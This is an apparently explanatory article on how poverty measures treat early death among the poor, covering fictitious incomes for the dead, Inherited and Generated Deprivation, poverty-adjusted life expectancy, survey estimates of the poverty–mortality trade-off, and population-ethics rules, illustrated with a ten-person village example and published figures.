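| Treatment of the dead | Headcount if the villager on 2 dies | Headcount if a villager on 20 dies | Poverty gap if the villager on 2 dies | Poverty gap if a villager on 20 dies |
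|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the count | 22% | 33% | 0.067 | 0.156 |
| Past income | 30% | 30% | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 0 for the poor, past income for the rest | 30% | 30% | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Welfare-neutral income of 0.3 | 30% | 40% | 0.157 | 0.237 |

With everyone alive, the headcount ratio is 30% and the poverty gap is 0.140. If the dead are given the welfare-neutral income, both measures rise more when a villager on 20 dies than when the poorest villager dies, because the richer villager's income drops by more. If both were ill and the council had one dose of medicine, it would get a better score by saving the richer one. If the dead are instead given an income of 0 if they were poor and their past income if they were not, saving the poorest villager gives the lower poverty gap.

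Lefebvre and colleagues expect their adjustment to make health care for the poor look better than cash transfers to the elderly poor. Whether it does depends on the poverty measure, as in the village council's earlier choice between medicine for the poorest villager and a supplement of 2 for the villager with an income of 8. With the welfare-neutral income of 0.3, the supplement still gives a lower headcount ratio than the medicine (20% against 30%) and a slightly lower poverty gap (0.137 against 0.140). Only the squared gap is lower with the medicine (0.084 against 0.110).

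If the welfare-neutral income is at or above the poverty line, the dead no longer count as poor but remain in the denominator, so the death of a poor person lowers the poverty rate. If that income were 12 in the village, the death of the villager on 2 would lower the rate from 30% to 20%, a larger drop than if the village had stopped counting that person. Lefebvre and colleagues reply that no poor person's life is then worth living, so the mortality paradox is hardly relevant.

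The poverty gap can fall when a poor person dies even if the fictitious income assigned to the dead is well below the poverty line. If the welfare-neutral income were 5, the death of the villager on 2 would lower the gap from 0.14 to 0.11. To avoid counting a poor person's death as an improvement, the fictitious income has to be capped at what that person would have had, which reintroduces the unknown incomes that Lefebvre and colleagues wanted to avoid.

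### How much the corrections change published figures

The Belgian estimates use survey data from 2006 for people aged 60 and over. Belgium has no tables of life expectancy by income, so Lefebvre and colleagues inferred it from tables by education. They then multiplied the size of each income group by the ratio of the life expectancy of the richest people in Flanders to that of the group. This added the people who would have been alive if everyone had lived as long as the richest.

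The old-age poverty rate rose from 20.8% to 21.7% when people who had died early were added back with their past incomes, and to 29.0% when they were given the welfare-neutral income instead. Both adjusted rates cover the same people and use the same poverty line, so the 7.3-point difference consists entirely of people who weren't poor when they were alive. The larger correction mostly measures how many people above the poverty line die early, although Lefebvre and colleagues describe it as revealing hidden poverty.

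Giving the dead an income also changes which sex looks poorer. In Wallonia, 21.6% of older women and 18.9% of older men are poor on the standard figures. When the dead are assigned the welfare-neutral income, the rates are 29.4% for women and 31.9% for men. The men's rate rises more because men die younger.

The smaller correction disappears if the poverty line is recalculated to include the dead. Belgium's line is relative, set at 60% of the median income, and adding the missing people lowers the median. Using past incomes for the dead, Lefebvre and colleagues found that the line fell by about 125 euros and the poverty rate was 20.5%, slightly below the original figure.

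The European study applies the same method to 2007 data. In each country, it gives everyone aged 60 and over the life expectancy of the highest income class for their sex. The table shows old-age poverty rates for six of the 11 countries.

| Country | Unadjusted | Past income for the dead | Welfare-neutral income for the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 24.5% | 26.2% | 38.5% |
| Portugal | 24.9% | 25.5% | 27.8% |
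| Italy | 20.8% | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| Hungary | 10.7% | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| Sweden | 10.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Czech Republic | 5.5% | 5.7% | 19.0% |

Estonia has large corrections because its poorer men die so early. At 60, men in the lowest income class could expect to live another 11.7 years and men in the highest another 21.6, so each man in the lowest class counts as 1.85 people. Portugal has slightly more old-age poverty than Estonia before the correction and slightly less after it. In the Czech Republic, 13 of the 19 points in the last column come from people who weren't poor.

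Measures that give extra weight to deep poverty react even more strongly to the welfare-neutral income. Sweden's squared gap rises from 0.6% to 4.9%, because the added people are far poorer than almost anyone alive there. The smallest corrections in the table, such as 0.2 points, could easily be artefacts of the study's method, which infers mortality by income from mortality by education and assumes that the two rankings match.

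Global poverty figures also depend on differences in birth rates, which Ravallion estimated outweighed differences in death rates in the 1990s. Together, births and deaths slowed the developing world's reduction in "$1 a day" poverty by an amount equal to 10 to 50% of the trend. Later studies have estimated the effect of mortality in particular countries, mostly by measuring how many poor people are missing at a given time rather than how much mortality contributed to a trend.

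Over a few years, the effect of deaths can be very small. Cogneau and Grimm looked at how the Indonesian income distribution would have changed between 1993 and 2000 if the people who died had stayed in it. The deaths lowered measured poverty only slightly. All demographic changes together, including migration and rising education, had an effect ten to twenty times as large.

They also simulated a population of 10,000 to see how large the effect could get. When 3% of people died and the deaths were concentrated among the poor, the poverty rate fell by about two percentage points. If 10% of people were below the poverty line at the start, that drop removed a fifth of measured poverty. In Indonesia, about 3% of males and 2% of females in the survey died between 1993 and 1997, so the small effect there suggests that deaths were less concentrated among the poor than in the simulation. An old-age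 poverty rate reflects decades of such deaths rather than four years of them.

### How the missing would affect everyone else

All of these corrections leave the incomes of the living unchanged, although a death can change them. Cogneau and Grimm studied this effect within households in Indonesia, where mortality fell between 1993–1997 and 1997–2000. The fall raised measured poverty slightly because more poor people survived to be counted. It also lowered measured poverty by roughly the same amount because fewer households suffered a death, and households that had suffered one tended to be poorer than similar households that had not. A correction that restores the dead but leaves their families' incomes unchanged can therefore overstate how much poverty the deaths concealed.

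Across a whole economy, the effect on poverty is harder to predict. In their overlapping-generations model, Lefèbvre and colleagues give everyone the survival chances of the richest class, which has three consequences. More workers share the same stock of capital, which lowers wages. The added people are mostly poor and save less, so capital builds up more slowly. But people who expect a longer old age save more for it, which raises wages. If the first consequence dominates, adding the missing people back raises poverty measured against a fixed line. If the extra saving dominates, poverty can rise or fall. A relative poverty line makes the outcome even harder to predict because it moves with the median income.

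To see which effect was stronger, they fitted the model to French data from 1820 to 2010, with ten income classes. Restoring the missing people lowered incomes slightly, so the extra saving did not make up for the other two effects. With a poverty line of $1 a day, the standard poverty rate in the early nineteenth century was about three percentage points too low. For relative poverty among people over 50, the difference exceeded five points in some years. The bias at the $1 line had almost disappeared by the twentieth century, so standard figures understate how far absolute poverty has fallen in France since 1820.

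These numbers come from a simulation that takes productivity growth as given and sets it to match the historical path of national income, so changes in survival can have little effect on incomes. The model also gives every income class the same number of children, so it leaves out the effect of differences in birth rates between classes.

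## Adding years of life lost to years lived in poverty

A statistician can treat early death as a deprivation in its own right and add the years of life lost to the years lived in poverty. This avoids having to guess what income the dead would have had, but the statistician must decide how many years of poverty are as bad as one lost year of life.

### Why averaging two rates fails

The simplest approach is to average a poverty rate and a mortality rate, but Baland and colleagues show that this average can still improve when a poor person dies. They compare three societies with two births a year, where nobody lives more than two years. Newborns are never poor, so the societies differ only in what has happened to the two one-year-olds. The mortality rate is the share of people born in the last two years who have already died.

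| Society | One-year-olds | Poverty rate | Mortality rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both poor | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | One poor, one dead | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C | Both dead | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The only difference between A and B, and between B and C, is that one more poor person has died. Yet the average gets worse from A to B and better from B to C. Each death raises the mortality rate by 25 percentage points, but the poverty rate is a share of the living, so it falls by 17 points after the first death and 33 points after the second.

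Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because any pair of weights produces the same contradiction in some populations. In the village of ten, the average of the two rates starts at 15%. It rises to 16.1% when the villager on 2 dies and to 16.3% when the villager on 6 dies too, but it falls back to 15% when the villager on 8 also dies, so the village gets the same score with all three dead as with all three alive and poor.

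The Human Poverty Index, which the UN Development Programme used to publish, combined deprivation among the living with the probability that a newborn would die before 40. Baland and colleagues show that, as poor children die, a simplified version of the index goes through the same sequence of 0.25, 0.29 and 0.25.

The better-known Human Development Index uses average income instead of a poverty rate, and critics object to its hidden trade-offs. Ravallion found that its formula typically gives an extra year of life a higher value in a rich country than in a poor one. According to the World Bank's *Exploring a new measure of human development*, the weights in such indices are unrelated to the trade-offs people would make for themselves.

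### Adding people before dividing

Baland and colleagues avoid the contradiction by adding the number of poor people and the number of prematurely dead before dividing by anything. Someone who is poor this year contributes one person-year of poverty. Someone who has died but would still be below an age threshold this year contributes one person-year prematurely lost. The sum counts no one twice, since nobody can be both poor and dead.

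They call the resulting index Inherited Deprivation:

ID = (p + γd) / (f + p + d)

Here p is the number of poor people, f is the number of living people who aren't poor, and d is the number who have died but would otherwise still be below the age threshold. The weight γ (gamma) sets how bad a lost year is compared with a year in poverty. At γ = 1, societies A, B and C all score 0.5. At γ = 2, they score 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so each death worsens the score by the same amount.

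Baland and colleagues derive this formula from seven axioms. Four of them determine most of its form:

- A death no longer affects the index once the person would have reached the age threshold.
- Being alive and not poor is better than being poor or prematurely dead.
- Birth years matter only for deciding which of the dead still belong in the count.
- If deprivation falls in one group and stays the same in everyone else, total deprivation falls.

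The other three axioms are technical. They require that people's names don't matter, that duplicating the whole population changes nothing, and that a small enough group cannot reverse a ranking. Any index that satisfies all seven axioms ranks populations exactly as Inherited Deprivation does for some positive γ. The fourth axiom in the list also requires γ to be constant. A group can consist of a single person, so the weight on that person's lost year cannot depend on poverty or mortality elsewhere.

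With an age threshold of 50, a year lost by an infant counts the same as a year lost by a 48-year-old, but the infant's death stays in the index for 49 years and the 48-year-old's for only one.

### Counting deaths in the year they happen

Inherited Deprivation requires decades of mortality records for a country whose borders haven't moved. When Baland and colleagues calculated its mortality component for France, the figure dropped in 1919 because Alsace-Lorraine had become French again after the First World War. This added the region's living residents to the French data but not the people who had died there under German rule.

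The index also responds slowly to policy. Rwanda's figure still includes children killed in the 1994 genocide. Their deaths are part of the country's deprivation, but counting them is of little use for judging the present government.

To address both problems, Baland and colleagues propose a second index, Generated Deprivation, which assigns all the years that a person loses to the year of the death:

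GD = (p + γY) / (f + p + Y)

Y = Σ n_a × μ_a × (â − a − 1)

In the second formula, â is the age threshold, n_a is the number of people alive at age a, and μ_a is the share of them who die during the year. The sum runs over all ages below the threshold. Deaths happen at the end of the year, so with a threshold of 50, someone who dies at 20 has already lived that year and loses the remaining 29.

Generated Deprivation follows from three axioms. It must equal Inherited Deprivation in a stationary population, where births and death rates stay constant. It must not depend directly on deaths from earlier years. Its value for a whole population must be a weighted average of the values for its subgroups, which allows comparisons between men and women or between regions.

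Baland and colleagues illustrate the difference with a catastrophe that lasts one period. One person is born each period, everyone normally lives exactly three periods, and nobody is ever poor. The age threshold is three periods and γ is 1. At the end of period 0, all three living people die. The oldest would have died then anyway, but the one-year-old loses one period and the newborn loses two.

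| Period | Inherited Deprivation | Generated Deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (catastrophe at the end) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three people who should be alive are missing in period 1 and one is missing in period 2, so Inherited Deprivation is 2/3 and then 1/3. In period 0, Generated Deprivation divides the three lost periods by the sum of those periods and the three living people, which gives 3/6. It then returns to zero. Both indices count three lost periods in total. Haiti shows a similar pattern. With an age threshold of 5, the mortality component of Generated Deprivation spikes in 2010, the year of the earthquake, while that of Inherited Deprivation has a smaller spike and stays above its trend for another four years.

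The choice between the indices matters for the mortality paradox. The table shows what happens at γ = 1 and a threshold of 50 if the villager with an income of 2 dies at the end of a year, aged either 30 or 60, and nothing else changes.

| Measure | Year of death, aged 30 | Following year | Year of death, aged 60 | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio | 30% | 22% | 30% | 22% |
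| Inherited Deprivation | 30% | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| Generated Deprivation | 76% | 22% | 30% | 22% |

If the villager dies at 30, Generated Deprivation rises sharply because it includes 19 lost years, but a year later it is lower than it was before the death. Anyone who compares a year before the death with a year after it, without looking at the deaths in between, will see an improvement. Inherited Deprivation avoids this for the 19 years in which the villager would still have been under 50.

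If the villager dies at 60, neither index corrects the paradox, because the death is above the age threshold and the villager drops out of the count. This exception covers many people, since Baland and colleagues use a threshold of 50 and the median age at death in their data is 64.

They defend the low threshold as a cautious minimum for how long a life should be. A society could choose a higher one, which would protect more people but treat more deaths as premature. Muszyńska-Spielauer, van Raalte and colleagues (2025), in *From lifespan inequality to lifespan inequity*, suggest setting the threshold at the most common age at death among adults. That threshold would depend on the country's mortality, so if adults began to die younger, it could fall and fewer deaths would count as premature.

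### How much worse a lost year is than a poor one

Decerf's *Mortality and poverty measurement* explains that the key question for an index that treats death as bad in itself is how it trades off poverty against mortality. Baland and colleagues argue that γ should be at least 1, so that a lost year is at least as bad as a year in poverty. If γ were 0.5, the death of a young villager living on 2 would lower Inherited Deprivation from 30% to 25%. A policy that only extended a poor person's life by a year would then count as making things worse.

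They also point out that few people who live in poverty choose suicide, although it is an option for most of them. This is fairly weak evidence about welfare, since people also stay alive because of their families, their religious beliefs or a fear of dying. Still, the argument only requires that few young people would rather be dead than poor.

Generated Deprivation gives another reason for the limit. Lost years enter both its numerator and its denominator, so additional deaths can lower the index if γ is small. Suppose γ is 0.2 and a villager on 20 dies at 39, losing ten years. The index falls from 3/10 (30%) to 5/20 (25%). In general, more early deaths raise the index only if γ is higher than the poverty rate among the living, so they never lower it if γ is 1 or more.

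At γ = 1, the death of a poor young person leaves Inherited Deprivation unchanged, but the village council still has an incentive to let the poorest villager die. Suppose the council again chooses between medicine for that villager, now aged 30, and a supplement that lifts the villager on 8 out of poverty. From the following year, Inherited Deprivation is 30% with the medicine and 20% with the supplement. It would be lower with the medicine only if γ were above 2.

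Which option scores better on Generated Deprivation depends on the year. In the year of the death, the index is 30% with the medicine and 72% with the supplement. In each later year, as long as the council keeps paying, the supplement scores better, at 11% against 30%. Anyone judging the council on this index would need to use its total over many years, because using the last year alone would reward the council for the death.

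### What the developing world loses to early death

Baland and colleagues calculated Generated Deprivation for 113 low- and middle-income countries, using World Bank poverty data and mortality estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study. They set γ at 1 and the age threshold at 50.

| | 1990 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Living population (millions) | 4,200 | 6,010 |
| Poverty rate | 44.9% | 11.7% |
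| Person-years in poverty (millions) | 1,886 | 703 |
| Person-years prematurely lost (millions) | 701 | 402 |
| Generated Deprivation | 52.8% | 17.2% |
| Share of deprivation due to early death | 27% | 36% |

In 2015, early death accounted for 402 million of the 1,105 million deprived person-years. Its share grew after 1990 because poverty fell faster than early mortality did. Most of the lost years come from the deaths of young children, who are more likely to die than older children and lose more years when they do. Deaths at age 5 or below accounted for almost 80% of the lost years in 1990 and close to 70% in 2015.

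These shares depend heavily on the threshold. If it were 80 instead of 50, early death would account for more than 60% of deprivation in 2015.

The estimates also depend on the poverty line, which was $1.90 a day. The World Bank replaced it with $2.15 in 2022 and with $3.00 in 2025. Only part of the increase reflects inflation, so under the current line, more people would count as poor in 2015 and early death would account for a smaller share of deprivation.

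Adding early deaths can substantially change how individual countries compare. In 1993, extreme poverty was slightly lower in Gabon (5.2% of people) than in Morocco (5.8%). But life expectancy was 59 years in Gabon and 67 in Morocco, and Generated Deprivation was higher in Gabon (17.9%) than in Morocco (15.7%). Azerbaijan drops 26 places in the rankings for 2010 and 2014 because its people still died early after extreme poverty had almost disappeared.

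The two measures disagree less often about trends. When Baland and colleagues compared each country with itself five years earlier, the poverty rate and Generated Deprivation moved in opposite directions in 8.4% of cases. This share rises to 26.9% if γ is so large that early death dominates the index. In the Comoros, for example, the poverty rate rose by 60% between 1990 and 2015, while Generated Deprivation fell by 23% because far fewer people died young.

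Botswana shows the opposite pattern. Its poverty rate fell by 12% between 1990 and 2001, but the HIV epidemic greatly increased early deaths. The increase in years of life lost roughly offset the reduction in poverty, so Generated Deprivation rose by only 0.7%.

This result is milder than the 18-year drop in Botswana's life expectancy would suggest, partly because of the age threshold. With a threshold of 50, someone who dies at 35 is counted as losing 14 years, even if they would otherwise have lived to 75.

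### Poverty-adjusted life expectancy

An index based on life expectancy counts the years that people lose at any age. Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2023), in *A Transparent Index of Well Being Accounting for Mortality*, propose poverty-adjusted life expectancy:

PALE = LE × (1 − θH)

LE is life expectancy at birth, H is the headcount ratio, and θ (theta) is the share of a year's welfare that someone loses by being poor. If θ is 0.75, a year in poverty is worth a quarter as much as a year out of poverty. At that value, a country with a life expectancy of 70 and a poverty rate of 30% has a PALE of about 54 years.

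The formula comes from a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed in 1953 to judge a society by the welfare someone could expect if they didn't know whose life they would live. A newborn in this position faces a probability V(a) of being alive at each age a and, if alive, a probability π(a) of being poor. Baland and colleagues make two simplifications. They give every age equal weight, and they allow only two levels of welfare for the living, u_N for a year out of poverty and u_P for a year in poverty. Death has a value of zero. Expected lifetime welfare is then

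EU = Σ V(a) × [u_N − π(a)(u_N − u_P)]

The probabilities of being alive add up to life expectancy. If people are equally likely to be poor at every age, π(a) is always H, and the expression becomes LE × [u_N − H(u_N − u_P)]. Dividing by u_N gives PALE, with θ = (u_N − u_P)/u_N. One lost year is as bad as 1/θ years in poverty, so 1/θ has the same meaning as γ.

In reality, the risk of being poor varies with age, and poor people die sooner. Baland and colleagues prove that the formula still holds in a stationary population. Suppose two people are born each year. One is poor and lives for a year, and the other is never poor and lives for two. Life expectancy is 1.5 years, and one of the three people alive at any time is poor, so PALE is 1.5 − 0.5θ. The welfare of the two lives is 1 − θ and 2, which also averages 1.5 − 0.5θ.

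*Integrating Mortality into Poverty Measurement through the Poverty Adjusted Life Expectancy Index* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2022) presents PALE as free of the mortality paradox. This is true in a stationary population, because life expectancy reflects the same deaths that reduce the number of poor people.

However, the paradox can return after a one-off disaster. Suppose the village normally has a life expectancy of 70. At θ = 1, its PALE is 49 years. If an epidemic kills the villager on 2, life expectancy drops that year but returns to 70 afterwards. The poverty rate is still 22%, so PALE rises to 54 years, even though no survivor is better off.

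### Comparisons that don't depend on the weight

Some comparisons give the same result for every θ between 0 and 1. Suppose one society has a life expectancy of 60 and 5% of its people are poor, while another has a life expectancy of 68 and 15% are poor. A newborn in the first society can expect 57 years out of poverty and 3 in it, compared with about 58 and 10 in the second. People in the second society can expect more years of both kinds, so they are better off unless a year in poverty is worse than being dead.

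To check whether this is true of any pair of societies, we need only calculate PALE at θ = 0 and θ = 1. If both values favour the same society, so does every θ in between. PALE equals life expectancy at θ = 0 and the number of years a newborn can expect to live out of poverty at θ = 1. Researchers at Harvard had already proposed the second measure in 2018 as "poverty-free life expectancy" and estimated it for 90 countries, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *‘Poverty-free life expectancy’ proposed as new global metric*.

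In 2019, Bangladesh had more extreme poverty than Pakistan (6.7% against 4.3%) but a higher life expectancy (73.6 years against 64.8). A newborn could expect 68.8 years out of poverty in Bangladesh and 62.1 in Pakistan, so Bangladesh ranks higher whatever the weight.

Baland and colleagues applied this test to 120 countries from 1990 to 2019. In 23% of the comparisons between countries in the same year, one country had more poverty but the other had higher mortality. PALE ranked the two countries the same way for every θ from 0 to 1 in 37% of these conflicts. When they compared each country with itself five years earlier, poverty and mortality conflicted in 27% of the comparisons, and PALE gave the same ranking for every θ in 38% of those. It resolved more conflicts in recent years because differences in extreme poverty have shrunk, so differences in life expectancy more easily outweigh them.

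Baland, Cassan and Decerf (2025) report in *Integrating mortality into poverty measurement through the Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy* that Botswana's PALE at θ = 1 fell from 42 to 32 years between 1990 and 2000. Life expectancy, which is PALE at θ = 0, also fell, so the country became worse off whatever the value of θ. A newborn in 2000 could expect to spend fewer years in poverty than one in 1990, but only because life was much shorter.

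Like ordinary life expectancy, PALE is calculated for a hypothetical newborn who faces the current year's conditions throughout life. Botswana's figure for 2000 therefore reflects how bad conditions were that year, and is a poor guide to how long children born in 2000 have actually lived.

PALE gives the same weight to an extra year for an 80-year-old as to an extra year for a child. For people who care more about very short lives, Baland and colleagues offer a variant called expected deprivation. It is the share of a normal lifespan that a newborn can expect to lose to death before an age threshold or, weighted by θ, to spend in poverty. With a threshold of 50 and θ = 1, it fell from 50% in 1990 to 15% in 2019 across the countries they studied. If the threshold is above everyone's age at death, expected deprivation ranks societies exactly as PALE does.

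### Asking people to choose

When PALE doesn't settle a conflict, the answer depends on θ. To estimate it, Decerf and colleagues surveyed 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked whether respondents would buy a drug that let them live longer but left their households in poverty for the rest of their lives. In another version, buying the drug would halve the household's income instead. They varied how long respondents would live with and without the drug.

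An answer to the first version implies a value of θ. Someone who has ten years left and is just willing to exchange them for 20 years in poverty values a year in poverty at half a normal year, so their θ is 0.5. They gain ten years of life by accepting 20 years in poverty, or two years in poverty for each year gained.

The average and median answers imply a θ between 0.5 and 1. Decerf and colleagues take 0.75 as their benchmark, which makes one lost year as bad as 1.33 years in poverty. The results were similar across countries and demographic groups, and changed little when respondents answered on behalf of someone else or saw pictures illustrating the lower standard of living.

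This range is narrow enough to resolve some conflicts but not others. In the earlier pair of societies, with life expectancies of 60 and 68, if poverty in the longer-lived one were 35% instead of 15%, the shorter-lived society would be better for any θ above 0.38, and therefore across the whole survey range. If poverty in the longer-lived society were 20%, the ranking would reverse at a θ of 0.75, the benchmark value.

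The survey asks respondents about an imagined choice, and many of them have never been poor. It also describes poverty by national standards. A person below the British poverty line usually lives on far more than $3 a day, so extreme poverty should take away a larger share of welfare than poverty in Britain does. An analyst who applies 0.75 to both probably underestimates how bad extreme poverty is.

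### Pandemic deaths and pandemic poverty

Governments often compare deaths with economic losses by using the value of a statistical life, an amount of money based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Many people object to putting a price on life, and the method usually adds up losses regardless of whether rich or poor people bear them. Measuring both deaths and poverty in years avoids these problems, but it ignores any loss of income that doesn't push someone below the poverty line.

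*Death and Destitution* (Ferreira, Sterck and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, updating estimates that the same four economists had made a few months earlier. It estimates that people in 145 countries had lost 19.3 million years of life to the virus by mid-December 2020. For each person who died, the economists counted the years that someone of the same age in that country would normally still have lived. With an age threshold of 50, most of these years would not have counted, because the virus mainly killed older people.

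The estimate of additional poverty comes from comparing economic forecasts from January 2020 with those from October. At a poverty line of $1.90 a day, the pandemic added more than 120 million years of poverty, or about six for every year of life lost. The deaths therefore did more harm than the added poverty only if losing a year of life is worse than spending about six years in poverty.

Ferreira and colleagues considered it plausible to equate one lost year of life with five to 20 years of poverty. The later survey suggests one to two years, which would make poverty the larger harm worldwide. At the benchmark of 1.33, the lost years of life are equivalent to only 26 million years of poverty.

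Rich countries have older populations, so the virus killed more people there, while most of the extreme poverty appeared in poor countries. Decerf and colleagues applied their survey range to newer estimates for 2020 and 2021, which use excess deaths instead of officially recorded ones. They conclude that poverty caused the greater loss in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and that deaths did in the others.

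The 2020 figures are rough. Official counts missed many deaths (Burundi's records imply a loss of only 14 years of life nationwide), and Ferreira and colleagues assumed the additional poverty would last just one year. They also left out the future effects of closed schools and poor nutrition. More complete data could raise either total.

### One index or two figures

Some economists would rather publish poverty and mortality separately. Ravallion, for example, has argued for a set of credible indicators instead of a single multidimensional one. Two separate figures contain more information than one combined figure. At θ = 1, a PALE of 49 years could describe a country where people live to 70 and 30% are poor, or one where they live to 54 and 10% are poor. These countries need different policies. Separate figures also don't require the statistician to make a value judgement for everyone else.

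Baland and colleagues agree that such a dashboard is useful, but point out that it can't show whether things have improved overall when its indicators move in opposite directions. A government with a limited budget still has to choose between a clinic and a cash transfer. If it has only the two figures, it will weigh them anyway, perhaps without saying how. Baland and colleagues also think a single number has a better chance of competing with GDP in public debate.

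These positions can be reconciled. PALE is the product of two published figures, so an agency can report life expectancy and the poverty rate, along with the value of θ at which a comparison would change, and let readers apply their own judgement.

Publishing poverty and mortality figures separately does not protect against the mortality paradox if people look only at the poverty rate or if an official's only target is the poverty rate.

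### Should the early deaths of poor people count for more?

Inherited Deprivation, Generated Deprivation and PALE don't record whether poverty and early death affect the same people. Many economists who study multidimensional poverty think this matters, because someone who is poor and also dies young has a much worse life than someone who suffers only one of these. In the village, the indices can even seem to give more weight to a rich person's early death than to a poor person's. At γ = 1, Inherited Deprivation stays at 30% if the villager with an income of 2 dies young but rises to 40% if a villager with an income of 20 does. The headcount ratio changes in the same way when every dead person has a fictitious income below the poverty line.

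Baland and colleagues respond that the total number of years lost matters most, and that how these years are distributed between rich and poor is secondary. They also reject the idea that a death is worse for a society if the person would have been poor. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are all poor, and only the women would later escape poverty. If all the women die, 50 poor men are left, whereas if all the men die, the 50 women left are no longer poor.

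If the statistician gives the dead the incomes they would have had, the poverty rate is 50% in both scenarios. Inherited Deprivation at γ = 1 is 100% when the surviving men are poor and 50% when the surviving women are not. Baland and colleagues prefer the Inherited Deprivation result because both scenarios have the same number of deaths, but only the first has living people who are poor.

This example supports ignoring incomes that people never had. It doesn't show that the years a person actually spent in poverty are irrelevant, and Baland and colleagues suggest two ways to include them.

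One approach is to count people as deprived only if their years in poverty and their years lost add up to more than some limit. With a limit of 20 years and an age threshold of 50, someone who was poor for 15 years and died at 39 would count, because they lost another ten years, but someone who died at the same age without ever being poor would not.

The other is to compare each life with a reference life, such as 40 years without poverty. At θ = 0.75, a person who lived for 60 years and was poor for 30 of them falls below this standard, because their life is equivalent to 37.5 years without poverty.

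Both methods require records that track the same people over time and show both when they were poor and when they died. Most countries don't have such records, though a hospital or benefits agency might have them for the people it serves. Even then, the results come late, because a whole life can't be classified until the person has died or passed the limit.

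## Choosing a rule for populations of different sizes

The repairs described so far apply to people who were born and then died. Someone who was never born leaves no death record, so a statistician can't assign them a fictitious income or count their lost years. If the poorest villager had never been born, both the headcount ratio and Inherited Deprivation in the village of ten would be 22% instead of 30%.

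Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its rules usually rank whole histories of the world by welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them. To apply the rules to the village, suppose each villager's yearly welfare equals their income and everyone would normally live to 80. If one unit of lifetime welfare is 80 years at a yearly welfare of 1, the villagers' lifetime welfare levels are 2, 6, 8 and seven 20s, the same as their incomes.

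### People alive now and people who ever live

A snapshot score covers the people alive at one moment, while a lifetime score covers everyone who ever lives and counts each person's whole life as a single entry. The table shows what happens to both scores if the poorest villager dies at 40 or is never born, and nobody else's welfare changes.

| Score | All ten live to 80 | Poorest dies at 40 | Poorest never born |
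|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot average (after the death) | 15.6 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Lifetime average | 15.6 | 15.5 | 17.1 |

The snapshot average is the same whether the villager dies at 40 or is never born. In the lifetime average, a villager who dies at 40 still counts as one of ten people, with a lifetime welfare of 1 instead of 2, while a villager who was never born isn't counted.

The distinction bears on the earlier objection that average utilitarianism recommends the death of everyone below the average. Kanbur and Mukherjee credit this objection to Cowen's *Normative population theory* (1989). *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) gives an extreme example in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best lives today reach 10, and one person enjoys only 900. A rule that averages happiness at each moment and adds up the averages requires us to kill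 that person.

The objection is correct for snapshot averages. If the three villagers below the mean die, the snapshot average rises from 15.6 to 20. But if all three die at 40, the lifetime average falls to 14.8, because they lose good years and are still counted. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, draw the same distinction and therefore apply all their rules to lifetime welfare. So the objection does not apply to average utilitarianism as philosophers now usually define it, though it still applies to most published averages, which are snapshots.

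A lifetime average rises when someone with only bad years ahead dies. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds it intuitive that an early death makes things better in such a case, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone should cause the death.

Using lifetime welfare isn't enough if people still drop out of the count when they die. Grill shows this with two people, one of whom lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other either lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48. Suppose a statistician averages the lifetime welfare of the people alive in each year and adds up the averages:

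- If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, which gives 5,600.
- If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, which gives 5,730.

The death takes two units of welfare from the second person but raises the score by 130. Grill avoids this by counting each life only in the year it starts.

That version has a different fault. Its score can rise when everyone is worse off, as *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies against the Sum of Averages* (2023) points out in reply to Grill. Suppose two people born in one year have lifetime welfare of 10 and 2, and a third, born the next year, has 2. The yearly averages are 6 and 2, which add up to 8. If the second person were born a year later and all three were one unit worse off, the averages would be 9 and 1, which add up to 10.

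### What the main rules recommend

The neutral level is the lifetime welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually set it at 0. The critical level is the lifetime welfare at which adding a person leaves the outcome equally good. Adding someone makes the outcome better if their lifetime welfare is above the critical level and worse if it is below.

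In the formulas below, u_i is the lifetime welfare of person i, n is the number of people who ever live, and c is a fixed critical level, here 5. Negative utilitarianism aims only to reduce suffering, so its formula uses s_i, the suffering in person i's life. Suppose the poorest villager would suffer 4 units over 80 years and the other nine would suffer 1 unit each. A possible eleventh villager would have a lifetime welfare of 3 and would suffer 3 units. A higher score is better in every row.

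| Rule | Formula | All ten live to 80 | Poorest dies at 40 | Poorest never born | Eleventh villager added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | (1/n) × Σ u_i | 15.6 | 15.5 | 17.1 | 14.5 |
| Total utilitarianism | Σ u_i | 156 | 155 | 154 | 159 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Σ (u_i − c) | 106 | 105 | 109 | 104 |
| Negative utilitarianism | −Σ s_i | −13 | −11 | −9 | −16 |
| Maximin | min u_i | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
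| Leximin | Compare the worst-off, then the next worst-off, and so on | – | Worse | Better | Worse |

Of these rules, only negative utilitarianism counts the death as an improvement, because it gives no weight to the good years the villager loses. The non-birth counts as a loss only under total utilitarianism.

Maximin compares only the worst-off person in each outcome, so it doesn't count it as a loss when one villager's death at 40 reduces their lifetime welfare from 8 to 4. Leximin does, because it also compares the second and third worst-off.

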